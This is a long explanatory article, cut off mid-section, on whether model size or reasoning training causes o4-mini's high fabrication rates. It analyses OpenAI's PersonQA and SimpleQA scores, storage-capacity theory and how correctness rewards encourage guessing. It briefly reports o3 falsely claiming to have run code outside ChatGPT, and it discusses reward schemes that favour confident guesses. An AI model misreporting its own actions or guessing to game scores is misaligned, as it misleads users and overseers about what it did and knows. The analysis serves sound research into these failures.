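# Model size and reasoning training as causes of fabrication in small models

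## The o4-mini result and its two explanations

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, sometimes answer factual questions with fluent, confident falsehoods, such as the wrong birthplace for a minor politician. Researchers call these answers hallucinations or fabrications. In April 2025, OpenAI published a system card (a document of test results that accompanies a release) for two new models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025). On PersonQA, a test of facts about people, o4-mini answered 48% of the questions wrongly, compared with 33% for o3 and 16% for the older o1. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions on many subjects, the figures were 79%, 51% and 44%, respectively.

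| Model | PersonQA right | PersonQA wrong | PersonQA neither | SimpleQA right | SimpleQA wrong | SimpleQA neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 20% | 79% | 1% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 47% | 44% | 9% |

The "neither" columns are calculated by subtraction and represent questions to which the model gave no specific answer. OpenAI tested the version of o1 in service at the time, so the o1 figures may differ slightly from those it published when o1 was released.

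o4-mini got the fewest questions right and the most wrong on both tests. On PersonQA, o3 gave more right answers than o1 but also twice as many wrong ones. This was possible because o1 had left more than a third of the questions unanswered.

### What a small reasoning model is

A language model is a very large formula that takes in text and predicts the next word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the billions of numbers in the formula, called parameters, and a model's size is the number of parameters it has. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models that anyone can download, lists 116.8 billion parameters for the larger model and 20.9 billion for the smaller. OpenAI has not published counts for o1, o3 or o4-mini, so outsiders know that o4-mini is small only from its name and OpenAI's description of it.

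Training starts with pre-training, in which the model predicts the next word over an enormous body of text (trillions of word pieces for the gpt-oss models) and picks up grammar, style and facts. It learns some facts more reliably than others. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) contrasts spelling, which follows regular patterns that a large model masters, with a pet's birthday, which no pattern predicts. The model has to memorize a fact like the birthday, and it may well fail to do so if the fact appears only a few times in the training text.

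Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, and it turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and refuses some requests. Much of it can be reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A reasoning model has learned in post-training to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. All the o-series models are reasoning models, and OpenAI describes them as "trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought". OpenAI post-trained gpt-oss with techniques similar to o3's, and mentions using problems from coding, mathematics and science. A program can check the answers to many such problems, and the simplest reward for them is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, including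 "I don't know". OpenAI has not disclosed the exact rewards it used for the o-series.

All three models in the table went through reasoning training, so the table does not compare a model that had it with one that did not.

### How the two tests work

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a public set of 4,326 questions, each with a single answer that does not change over time. Examples include who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno) and whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. Hired annotators wrote the questions, and OpenAI kept a question only if a second annotator independently gave the same answer. After a third annotator answered a sample of 1,000, OpenAI estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty, which is small compared with the gaps in the table.

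The annotators also looked at four replies from OpenAI's own models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and had to drop any question that all four got right. The test is therefore deliberately hard. We can infer little from o4-mini's 79% error rate about how often it misleads people who ask it ordinary questions, though the rate is still useful for comparing models.

A language model compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reply that contradicts the reference answer in any way is incorrect, even if the contradiction is hedged. For example, if the question is which Dutch player scored in a certain match, a reply that names the right man but adds "I think a team-mate scored too" is incorrect. "Not attempted" covers abstention, which includes both a plain "I don't know" and a suggestion to look the answer up. Wei and colleagues checked 300 graded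 replies by hand and disagreed with the grader on two.

PersonQA is harder to assess. OpenAI describes it in a single line, as questions and publicly available facts about people. OpenAI has not released it, so outsiders cannot inspect the questions or test other models on them.

OpenAI's "hallucination rate" is the share of all questions that a model answers incorrectly, so "error rate" is a better name for it. In the April card, OpenAI writes that both tests measure accuracy on attempted answers, which might suggest that the percentages leave out abstentions. But if they did, right and wrong answers would add up to 100%, and for o1 on PersonQA they add up to 63%. OpenAI defines the rate more clearly in the August card for gpt-oss ("did the model answer the question incorrectly"). A month later, it published shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for o4-mini on SimpleQA that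 together account for all the questions.

The 48% error rate reported for o4-mini on PersonQA is less certain than it seems. When OpenAI reported results for the model again in August 2025, accuracy was still 36%, but the error rate had dropped to 36%. Abstentions rose from 16% to 28%, which accounts for the whole difference. OpenAI didn't say why, but it may have changed the model, the prompt or the grader. On SimpleQA the error rate changed much less, from 79% to 75%. By the August figure, o4-mini is still far worse than o1 on PersonQA but hardly worse than o3 was in April, and we don't know whether o3 would also have improved on a second run.

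### What OpenAI and Chowdhury proposed

OpenAI offered the first explanation in the April card, writing that o4-mini's poor performance on PersonQA "is expected, as smaller models have less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate more". OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) had already attributed the low accuracy of two earlier small models, GPT-4o mini and o1-mini, to what was likely the same lack of world knowledge, and the company repeated the point about gpt-oss in August 2025. Each time, OpenAI was commenting on scores and did not present an experiment that varied size alone. It is hard to doubt that less world knowledge lowers accuracy, but this doesn't by itself explain fabrication, because a model that lacks a fact can still admit that it doesn't know.

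Missing knowledge also doesn't fully explain the difference between o1 and o3. If it were the only cause, o3 should have made fewer errors than o1 on PersonQA, since it got more questions right. OpenAI notes in its system card that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both true and false, but this describes the pattern without explaining it. The company adds, "More research is needed to understand the cause of these results."

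Neil Chowdhury, a researcher at the non-profit AI lab Transluce and a former OpenAI employee, told TechCrunch that the lab suspected "the kind of reinforcement learning used for o-series ..." could worsen issues that "standard post-training pipelines" usually address. InsideHook's *Do OpenAI's New Models Have a Hallucination Problem?* quotes his remarks, and TechSpot reported the idea in much the same terms. On this hypothesis, reasoning training could increase fabrication by undoing some of the effect of other post-training, without having to create the tendency itself. The usual explanation of how this would happen is that rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing.

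The evidence offered for this at the time was thin. TechSpot cites as support Transluce's finding that o3 claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the results into its answer, which it could not do. But o3 made up an action here, whereas PersonQA asks for facts. We also can't tell where the habit came from without giving the same prompts to a comparable model that never had the suspected training.

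The amount of reinforcement learning is a better clue. OpenAI reports in *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* that it pushed reinforcement learning "an additional order of magnitude" in training compute while developing o3. If Chowdhury is right, o3 should therefore guess more than o1, and it did. But o3 and o4-mini also have web search and other tools built into how they reason, and a model used to looking things up might behave differently when it has to answer from memory. Because o1 and o3 differ in several ways, comparing them can't show which difference caused the extra guessing.

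OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told the New York Times that hallucinations are not "inherently more prevalent in reasoning models", as quoted in The Week's *AI hallucinations are getting worse*, while the company worked to reduce the rates in o3 and o4-mini. The Times article, which ran in Malaysia as The Star's *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025), had a standfirst saying that even the companies did not know why. Half a year earlier, OpenAI had leaned towards the opposite of Chowdhury's view. Its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, abstained on SimpleQA more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and the company thought they might be using their reasoning to identify gaps in their knowledge. The result for o3-mini is hard to reconcile with either explanation, because it is both small and a reasoning model, yet its PersonQA error rate was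 just 14.8%, according to TechSpot.

### Separating knowledge from guessing

The explanations are compatible. Both causes could be at work in o4-mini, and the error rate alone can't show how much each contributes, because a wrong answer requires that the model fail to produce the right one and that it answer anyway. It helps to measure these separately. Let accuracy be the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. Let the guess rate be the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of abstaining. Then

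error rate = (1 − accuracy) × guess rate.

This is true by definition, for any model on any test that sorts replies into right, wrong and abstained.

A hypothetical model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, answers 45 wrongly and abstains on 15. Its guess rate is the share of the 60 questions it didn't get right that it answered wrongly, which is 45/60, or 75%. Its error rate is 0.60 × 0.75 = 45%. If its maker builds a smaller version that gets only 20 questions right but has the same guess rate, the error rate rises to 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%. If the maker instead keeps the original size and trains the model never to abstain, and accuracy doesn't change, the error rate is 0.60 × 1.00, also 60%. A reader can't tell these two cases apart from the error rate alone, but can if the accuracy is also reported, because it is 20% in the first case and 40% in the second.

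Real models vary widely on both factors. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) gave 36 models 6,000 expert-level questions and told them to answer only if confident. They report what is in effect the guess rate but call it the "hallucination rate", so their figures look comparable to OpenAI's but are not. Partly correct answers count among those the model failed to get right. Claude 4.5 Haiku, from Anthropic's line of small models, got 16% of the questions right and had a guess rate of 26%. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, got 39% right and had a guess rate of 81%. These figures imply that Haiku answered about 22% of all questions wrongly and GPT-5 about 49%. A model can therefore fabricate less than another even if it knows far less.

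The natural way to connect the explanations to the formula is to assume that size mainly affects accuracy, because a smaller model stores fewer rare facts, and that rewards mainly affect the guess rate, because they shape what the model does when it lacks the fact. This assumption needs testing, because size might well affect guessing too. OpenAI argues that it can be easier for a small model to recognize its limits. A model that has learned no Māori can just answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to judge how sure it is. Evidence from Wei and colleagues points the other way. In their tests, the larger model of each pair stated confidence levels that better matched its actual accuracy. A small model that misjudges its confidence may guess when it shouldn't.

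Rewards can affect accuracy through lucky guesses. Suppose that 5 of the invented model's 40 right answers were lucky. Then it knew only 35 answers, and accuracy overstates its knowledge by 5 points. (The guess rate barely changes. The model guessed on 50 of the 65 questions it didn't know, which is 77%, where the formula gives 75%.) The size of this effect depends on the questions. A guess at a stranger's birthday has about one chance in 365 of being right, and about a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates of some kind, but a guess at a country or a decade will be right fairly often. The research group Epoch AI tries to remove the difference between bold and cautious models through its prompt for a revised version of the test. In the prompt, which Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* reproduces, the group tells the model that this is "a guessing game, not a test" and that wrong answers carry no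 penalty.

On PersonQA, o3 attempted 29 more questions per hundred than o1, and gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. If the two models had been equal in factual knowledge, about 41% of o3's extra attempts would have been correct. That rate is far too high for blind guesses about people's details, though perhaps not for guesses based on partial knowledge. Alternatively, o3 may have had more factual knowledge than o1.

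## What theory predicts from limited capacity and from rewards

Theories of storage explain why a small model stores fewer facts than a large one, and theories of reward explain why a model would answer a question when it lacks the relevant fact. Researchers disagree about whether limited storage can also make a model answer when it should abstain.

### How much a model can store

Researchers measure stored facts in bits. Picking one of two equally likely possibilities takes one bit, and picking one of K takes log₂ K bits. A birth month takes log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, and a birthday (day and month) takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. A fact that follows from a pattern takes fewer bits, because the model can partly work it out.

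A model's knowledge capacity is the number of bits it can hold. Later work starts from the estimate Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) made in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models from scratch only on short biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Since the details were random, no model could infer them, and the researchers knew how many bits the whole collection contained. They used each model's accuracy to work out the fewest bits it could have stored, then divided that by its number of parameters.

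With enough training, models of many shapes and sizes stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which by Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits did not reduce the capacity, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

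In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained hundreds of GPT-style models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters. On random data, the models memorized more until they reached a limit that depended on their size. Random data contain no people or birthplaces, so the figure needn't match Allen-Zhu and Li's. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits and uses the relationship to estimate a model's undisclosed size from its factual knowledge.

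Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute the idea that capacity rises in proportion to size. For sets of 45 to 49,920 random facts, they looked for the narrowest one-layer model that could memorize the whole set perfectly. (A model's width is the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent each word.) The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so a slightly wider model could hold many more. They attribute the earlier, more pessimistic results to too little training and tuning, and they showed their own models each fact up to 40,000 times. But their parameter count leaves out the table that holds a row of numbers for every name and answer. That table grew with the number of facts in their experiments, so much of the gain may disappear if we count it.

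We can compare o4-mini with o3 without knowing the exact rate, because in all three sets of experiments a larger model can store more, other things being equal. But if Basareh and colleagues are right, a model that has seen most facts only a few times stores far less than it could, and its training text may limit it more than its size does.

### Why rare facts go first

Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 1 bit per parameter after seeing each fact 100 times, and reached 2 bits only after about 1,000 times. When seven-eighths of the training text was unrelated junk, the models' capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 if they saw each fact 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 if they saw it 1,000 times.

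The training objective also favors common facts over rare ones. Pre-training scores the model on every word it predicts, so a fact that appears in 1,000 places counts for roughly 1,000 times as much as a fact that appears in one. A model short of space lowers its average error most by keeping the common fact. Guo and Li (2026) argue in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that grammar and patterns of reasoning take precedence over isolated facts because they are useful almost everywhere. The memory left for rare facts may then be far smaller than the parameter count suggests.

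A model can also store a fact too coarsely to recall it. *The Cost of Compression* (Wang, Xu and Guo, 2026) distinguishes this from never having seen the fact. In its example, a random fact with 10 possible answers takes 3.32 bits to store, so a memory of 160 bits can hold 48 such facts without error. If a model stores 96 of them in the same memory, it has only 1.67 bits for each, and by the paper's formula it must get at least 26% of them wrong, even though it has seen them all. More memory would prevent these errors, but it wouldn't help with facts that were missing from the training text.

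Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real model, Qwen3-8B. They trained a small add-on to the model on random facts, and the model got more of these facts wrong as their number grew. A larger add-on moved the point at which recall began to fail. But their main bound applies only to a model that must answer every question, so it doesn't predict what a model would do if it could abstain.

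To see how much size could matter, suppose one model has 2 billion parameters and another has 10 billion. Suppose both store 2 bits per parameter, have 1% of this capacity left for minor public figures, and store the most frequently mentioned figures first. Each person in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies has one of 67,200 possible birth dates (16.0 bits), 200 birth cities (7.6), 300 universities (8.2), 100 majors (6.6) and 263 employers (8.0). The pronoun and name add a few more bits, so each person takes roughly 50 bits.

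The small model then has 40 million bits for minor figures, enough to store 800,000 of these people. The large model has 200 million bits, enough for 4 million. If a test asks about 5 million such people equally often, the small model has the answer to 16% of the questions and the large model to 80%. If the training text mentions each person 100 times instead of 1,000, both shares halve, to 8% and 40%.

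The error rates in this example still depend on whether the models guess or abstain when they lack the answer. If both always guess, the small one gets nearly 84% of the questions wrong and the large one nearly 20%. If both always abstain, neither gets any wrong.

### From a missing fact to a false answer

A model that lacks a fact can still abstain, and a model that always abstains never fabricates. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) therefore focuses on coverage, meaning how many questions a system can answer correctly without ever giving a false answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) describes fabrication as a failure of control rather than of knowledge, and traces the choice between answering and abstaining to a small set of components inside the model.

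Guo and Li argue that a shortage of memory can also produce the false answer. They treat a model as a system that checks claims against a list of the facts it saw in training. Other plausible claims, such as every pairing of a minor politician with a town, vastly outnumber these facts. The system gives each claim a confidence score between 0 and 1, but its memory is too limited to store the whole list exactly.

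Their result is a rate-distortion theorem, which gives the least memory a system needs to keep its errors below a chosen level. It applies in the limit where there are many facts, but they make up a vanishing share of the plausible claims. The memory needed per fact is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) between the scores of facts and non-facts. A system therefore needs more memory if its scores separate facts from non-facts more sharply.

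Guo and Li then work out which errors a system with too little memory should make. They measure error by log loss, which punishes a confident mistake much more than a hesitant one. We might expect the best system to hedge, with middling scores for anything it remembers poorly. But the only optimum gives every fact the same high score, gives most non-facts a score of 0, and gives the remaining non-facts exactly the same score as the facts. With b bits of memory per fact, the share of non-facts that get the high score is

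q = 2^(−b).

A system that keeps only a short code for each fact behaves this way. A true claim always matches its code, but a false claim occasionally matches one too, and then nothing in memory distinguishes it from a true claim. Raising the score required to accept a claim doesn't help, because any cut-off that excludes these false claims also excludes all the facts.

With 10 bits per fact, the system accepts one non-fact in 1,024. With 5 bits it accepts one in 32, so it would accept about 11 of the 364 wrong birthdays a person could have, along with the right one. This calculation ignores the rule that each person has only one birthday, because the theorem assumes that facts are scattered at random among the claims. A system that used the rule could store a known person's birthday exactly in 8.5 bits.

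Several of the theorem's assumptions make the task easier than a real model's. The training data contain no errors, training finds the best solution, and any claim that isn't on the list counts as false, so the system never has to account for true facts it hasn't seen. The theorem still predicts fabrication under these assumptions, which strengthens the result. Other assumptions make the theorem harder to apply to real models. Real facts are less random than it requires, and its system scores claims it is given, whereas a model tested on PersonQA generates its own answers and can abstain.

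Guo and Li also analyse systems that simply accept or reject each claim, which can avoid more fabrication. By their formula, a system with about 2.3 bits per fact can accept every fact along with 20% of the non-facts. With the same memory, it can instead reject half the facts and accept only 1% of the non-facts. It can't reject every non-fact unless it also rejects every fact or has unlimited memory. With limited memory, reducing fabrication therefore means forgetting more facts, and the training objective determines the balance between the two.

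Guo and Li's experiments show both effects. They trained small models to distinguish 15,145 random strings of letters from all other strings of the same length. The models scored some of the other strings as high as the learned ones. When Guo and Li put more weight on recognizing the learned strings, the models accepted more of the other strings. They found a similar trade-off when they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on 10,000 random ID numbers and on 10,000 real book numbers. In all these experiments the model judged strings it was given, so the results don't show how often a model would invent an answer to a question.

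On SimpleQA, o4-mini gave wrong answers to 79 of every 80 questions that it didn't get right, a guess rate of 99%. Suppose that it decides whether to abstain using a memory test of the kind Guo and Li describe, which checks whether it knows the answer, and that it never withholds an answer it knows. A guess rate of 99% then corresponds to about 0.02 bits of memory per fact for this check, which is practically none. Its guess rate of 75% on PersonQA corresponds to about 0.4 bits. These figures are rough, because the test questions aren't a random sample of what the model doesn't know. But a model with no memory for this check could still abstain every time, so a shortage of memory alone can't explain why o4-mini almost never abstained on SimpleQA.

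### Why a small model could still abstain

Adam Kalai and three co-authors, most of them at OpenAI, had already given a different answer in a September 2025 preprint. The peer-reviewed version is *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They argue that pre-training makes fabrication likely even if the training text contains no errors, but that later training can remove it.

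The argument about pre-training rests on facts that appear only once. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else. The share of one-off statements, here 20%, is a good estimate (called the Good–Turing estimate) of the chance that the next birthday to come up is missing from the text. A pre-trained model imitates its training text, so it states birthdays about as readily as the text does, including birthdays it never saw. It can only guess at those, and nearly every guess is wrong. We should therefore expect it to fabricate birthdays at least about 20% of the time.

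The exact bound in the preprint from OpenAI holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, W is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the probabilities that the model and the training text give to the statements the model favours. If s is 20%, each person has 364 wrong dates and N is 100 million, the second and third terms subtract about 2 percentage points, so the minimum is about 18% for a perfectly calibrated model.

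This bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters. If o3 and o4-mini started from the same pre-training text, the bound gives both the same minimum, so it can't explain why the smaller one did worse. Another bound in the preprint could depend on size. Under it, a model's error rate is at least roughly twice the error rate of the best model of its kind at sorting valid statements from invalid ones. OpenAI's example is an old type of model that chooses each word from the two words before it. Such a model can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow "completely out of", because the "she" or "he" came too early in the sentence for it to use. A small modern model may likewise be unable to represent distinctions that a large one can, though nobody has calculated the bound for o4-mini.

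Both bounds apply to models that have only been pre-trained. OpenAI points out that a system that never fabricates is easy to build. It could use a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and respond "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system must have a large δ according to the bound. A large δ is not a fault in an assistant, since an assistant doesn't need to state birthdays as often as they appear in its training text.

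OpenAI adds that a model needs much less computation to be calibrated than to be accurate. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. A forecaster who knows only that it rains on 30% of days can be calibrated by forecasting a 30% chance of rain every day. Similarly, a small model that had learned only that it gets about one in six questions right on tests of this kind could report low confidence and abstain.

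But this model would also withhold the answers it knows. To give those and abstain on the rest, it has to tell known answers from unknown ones, question by question, and by Guo and Li's theorem that takes memory. So the two theories conflict less than they seem to. Kalai and colleagues are right that even a very small model can avoid fabrication, but Guo and Li's theorem implies that a model with too little memory must withhold some answers it knows to do so. It remains an open question how many a model of o4-mini's size would have to withhold, and neither theory gives a number for any real model.

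### How a correctness reward favours guessing

If a small model can abstain, the reward used in training may explain why it so often doesn't. A correctness reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, including abstaining. If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p on average, while abstaining earns 0. Guessing is therefore better whenever p is above zero.

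A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs c points, the average reward for guessing is

p − c(1 − p),

which is above zero only if p > c/(1 + c). With c = 3, the threshold is 3/4. A model that is 60% sure of an answer would earn 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 on average by giving it, and should abstain. At 80% it would earn 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2, and should answer. (OpenAI's preprint pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, which is a slip. The peer-reviewed version has 3.)

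Kalai and colleagues apply this argument mainly to benchmarks, the public tests on which developers compare their models. Of the ten popular benchmarks that OpenAI lists in the preprint, nine mark answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by these scores, so a model that guesses has an advantage over an otherwise identical model that abstains. This would favour guessing in both large and small models, with or without reasoning training. Developers can still choose models that abstain, and OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini, another small reasoning model, abstained on about half of SimpleQA.

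Telling a model about the penalty for errors isn't enough to make it careful. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA questions, with instructions equivalent to a penalty of 3 for errors. All four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. None of them is a small model, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to models with little capacity.

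The reasoning-training explanation requires a reward that acts on the model's parameters, not just a benchmark. Group relative policy optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning method, shows how this could work. In each round, the model answers the same question several times, and each answer receives a reward. To calculate an answer's advantage, training subtracts the group's average reward from that answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

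Suppose a model is asked eight times for a minor figure's birthplace. It makes one lucky guess, gives five wrong answers and abstains twice. Under a correctness reward, the average is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The lucky guess gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331, about +2.65. Each wrong answer and each abstention gets (0 − 0.125)/0.331, about −0.38. The table compares this with a reward that subtracts 3 points for a wrong answer.

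| Answer | Correctness reward | Advantage | Reward with a penalty of 3 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky guess (1 of 8) | 1 | +2.65 | 1 | +1.68 |
| Wrong answer (5 of 8) | 0 | −0.38 | −3 | −0.76 |
| Abstention (2 of 8) | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | +1.07 |

Under the correctness reward, the six guesses have an average advantage of +0.13 and the abstentions −0.38, so the update moves the model towards guessing. With the penalty, the guesses average −0.36 and the abstentions +1.07, so the update moves the model towards abstaining. An abstention can never get a positive advantage under a correctness reward, because it earns 0 and no answer in the group can earn less.

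How strongly a correctness reward encourages guessing depends on how often guesses succeed. If all eight answers sampled for a question earn 0, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from them. Eight blind guesses at a birthday include a correct one about 2% of the time, compared with 83% for eight guesses that each have a one-in-five chance. The reward should therefore encourage guessing most where the model knows enough to narrow down the answer.

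### Whether the habit would carry over to facts

Developers mostly use mathematics and coding problems for reasoning training, so the birthplace question makes the argument look stronger than it is. Correctness rewards can explain fabrications about people only if a model that learns to guess on those problems also guesses on questions of fact.

Because the same parameters produce answers to reasoning problems and factual questions, a model that has learned to finish every problem with a definite result might well do the same when someone asks for a birthplace it doesn't know. Fine-tuning on worked-out solutions, which uses no reward, could have a similar effect if nearly all the solutions end in an answer. Reasoning training might also undo some of the other post-training, as Chowdhury suggested. A model trained for a long time on problems that never call for admitting ignorance could lose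 the habit of abstaining.

There are also good reasons to doubt it. If a model rarely abstains on mathematics, there are few abstentions for the reward to discourage. In the example above, if all eight answers had been attempts, the update would have favoured the correct one over the others without directly teaching the model anything about abstaining. A model may also learn to behave differently in different settings, just as some students guess in exams but not in conversation.

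Reasoning at length also helps more with problems a model can work out than with facts it must recall. According to OpenAI's preprint, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reliably counts the letters in a word by spelling it out, while DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length, gets the count wrong. On such a task, persisting is a sensible response to uncertainty. Reasoning can't recover a birthplace that the model never stored, though it may help the model notice that it doesn't know, as OpenAI suggested of its first reasoning models. Theory therefore shows that a correctness reward favours guessing on the questions used in training, but it doesn't settle what happens on other questions.

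The explanations can still be tested against each other, because they predict different results when only one thing about a model changes.

| What changes alone | Limited capacity predicts | Correctness rewards predict |
|---|---|---|
| The model gets smaller | Accuracy on rare facts falls. The guess rate rises only if the model also gets worse at telling what it knows. | The guess rate stays about the same. The error rate rises only because accuracy falls. |
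| The model gets reasoning training with a correctness reward | Accuracy on rare facts and the guess rate stay about the same. | The guess rate rises if the habit carries over to facts. Accuracy may rise slightly through lucky guesses. |
| The reward starts to penalize wrong answers | The model stores no more facts than before. It makes fewer errors, but withholds some answers it knows. | The guess rate falls. Accuracy may fall slightly as lucky guesses disappear. |

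## OpenAI's published scores, generation by generation

We can check these predictions against the scores in OpenAI's model cards, but OpenAI never released two models that differ in only one respect. Each new model may differ from the last in size, training text, post-training and release date, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed the sizes of the models compared below. The scores are therefore observational evidence. They show how accuracy and guessing changed from model to model and can rule out some sweeping claims, but they don't identify which change in training was responsible.

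### Guess rates on PersonQA

o4-mini had two small predecessors with reasoning training, o1-mini and o3-mini. OpenAI (2025) published PersonQA scores for both in its *o3-mini System Card* that January. o1-mini got 19.6% of the questions right and 27.4% wrong, and o3-mini got 21.7% right and 14.8% wrong. Both had much lower accuracy than o4-mini's 36%, yet they made far fewer errors because they abstained so often, o1-mini on 53% of the questions and o3-mini on 63.5%. Their guess rates were 34% (27.4/80.4) and 19% (14.8/78.3), compared with 75% for o4-mini.

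The first column of OpenAI's table is headed "GPT 4o-mini", but it almost certainly reports scores for GPT-4o, a larger model. The text above the table refers to GPT-4o, and the column's accuracy of 28.4% and error rate of 52.4% match the 28% and 52% that the *GPT-4.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) listed for GPT-4o a month later. If the heading were right, we could compare o3-mini with a small model that had no reasoning training, and reasoning training would appear to have cut the guess rate from 73% to 19%.

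That second card also covers GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training and which OpenAI called its largest model at the time. The table below gives the guess rate implied by each score, including both reported scores for o1 and for o4-mini.

| Model | Reasoning training | Reported in 2025 | Accuracy | Error rate | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | yes | January | 21.7% | 14.8% | 19% |
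| o1 | yes | April | 47% | 16% | 30% |
| o1-mini | yes | January | 19.6% | 27.4% | 34% |
| o1 | yes | February | 55% | 20% | 44% |
| o4-mini | yes | August | 35.6% | 36.1% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | no | January | 28.4% | 52.4% | 73% |
| o4-mini | yes | April | 36% | 48% | 75% |
| o3 | yes | April | 59% | 33% | 80% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | February | 78% | 19% | 86% |

o3-mini, o1-mini and o1 guessed on fewer than half of the questions they didn't get right, and the other four models guessed on more than half. Size doesn't account for this, since there are large and small models on both sides. Reasoning training doesn't account for it either. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 never had it, and they guessed about as often as o3 and o4-mini did in April.

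Among the reasoning models, the three that guessed less came out before April 2025, and the two that guessed more came out that month. The newer models had extra reinforcement learning, which would fit Chowdhury's suspicion, but they also had the new training in using tools, and five models are too few to separate the effects of the two kinds of training.

In February, GPT-4.5 and o1 had almost the same error rate, 19% and 20%. But GPT-4.5 got 78% of the questions right and answered most of the rest incorrectly, while o1 got 55% right and left a quarter unanswered.

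### Splitting the gap into knowledge and guessing

The error rate is (1 − accuracy) × guess rate, so we can split the gap between two models into a part due to each factor. On PersonQA, o3 had an accuracy of 59% and a guess rate of 80%. Lowering its accuracy to o4-mini's 36% without changing the guess rate would raise its error rate from 33% to 51.5%, or by 18.5 points. Then lowering the guess rate to o4-mini's 75% would reduce the error rate by 3.5 points, to 48%.

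The order of the steps makes a small difference. If we lower the guess rate first, that takes off about 2 points and the extra missed questions add about 17. Averaging over the two orders gives +18 points for knowledge and −3 for guessing. In general, with m for the share of questions missed and g for the guess rate,

knowledge part = (m₂ − m₁) × (g₁ + g₂)/2

guessing part = (g₂ − g₁) × (m₁ + m₂)/2.

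This calculation uses OpenAI's scores, but OpenAI has not published the result. It describes the gap between two models without proving what caused it.

By this calculation, OpenAI's explanation fits the gap between o3 and o4-mini well. o4-mini made more errors than o3 because it got fewer questions right, even though it guessed slightly less often when it lacked the answer.

The comparison with o3-mini gives nearly the opposite result. o4-mini's error rate was 33 points higher, with knowledge contributing −7 points and guessing +40. The order matters more here, since the guessing part is 36 points in one order and 44 in the other, but guessing accounts for the whole rise in both. A lack of knowledge can't explain why o4-mini fabricated more than o3-mini, because o4-mini got more questions right.

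The label "knowledge" is approximate, since accuracy includes lucky guesses. Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini attempted 84 and o3-mini attempted 36.5. The 47.5 extra attempts came with 14.3 more right answers and 33.2 more wrong ones. o4-mini may have been able to answer more questions correctly, or o3-mini may have declined questions it could have answered. If both models could answer equally many, the −7 disappears and the whole 33-point rise comes from o4-mini declining fewer questions.

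Guessing less often would have reduced o4-mini's wrong answers more than higher accuracy would have. With o3's accuracy and its own guess rate, o4-mini would have answered about 31% of the questions wrongly instead of 48%. With its own accuracy and o3-mini's guess rate, it would have answered about 12% wrongly. The 12% figure is a little optimistic, because a model that abstains more often usually loses some right answers too.

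### The conflicting scores for o4-mini

The figures above use the April score. In August, OpenAI reported an error rate of 36.1% for o4-mini with almost the same accuracy, which lowers its guess rate from 75% to 56%. The next table repeats the split with both scores and adds a comparison with o1's April result. The parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.

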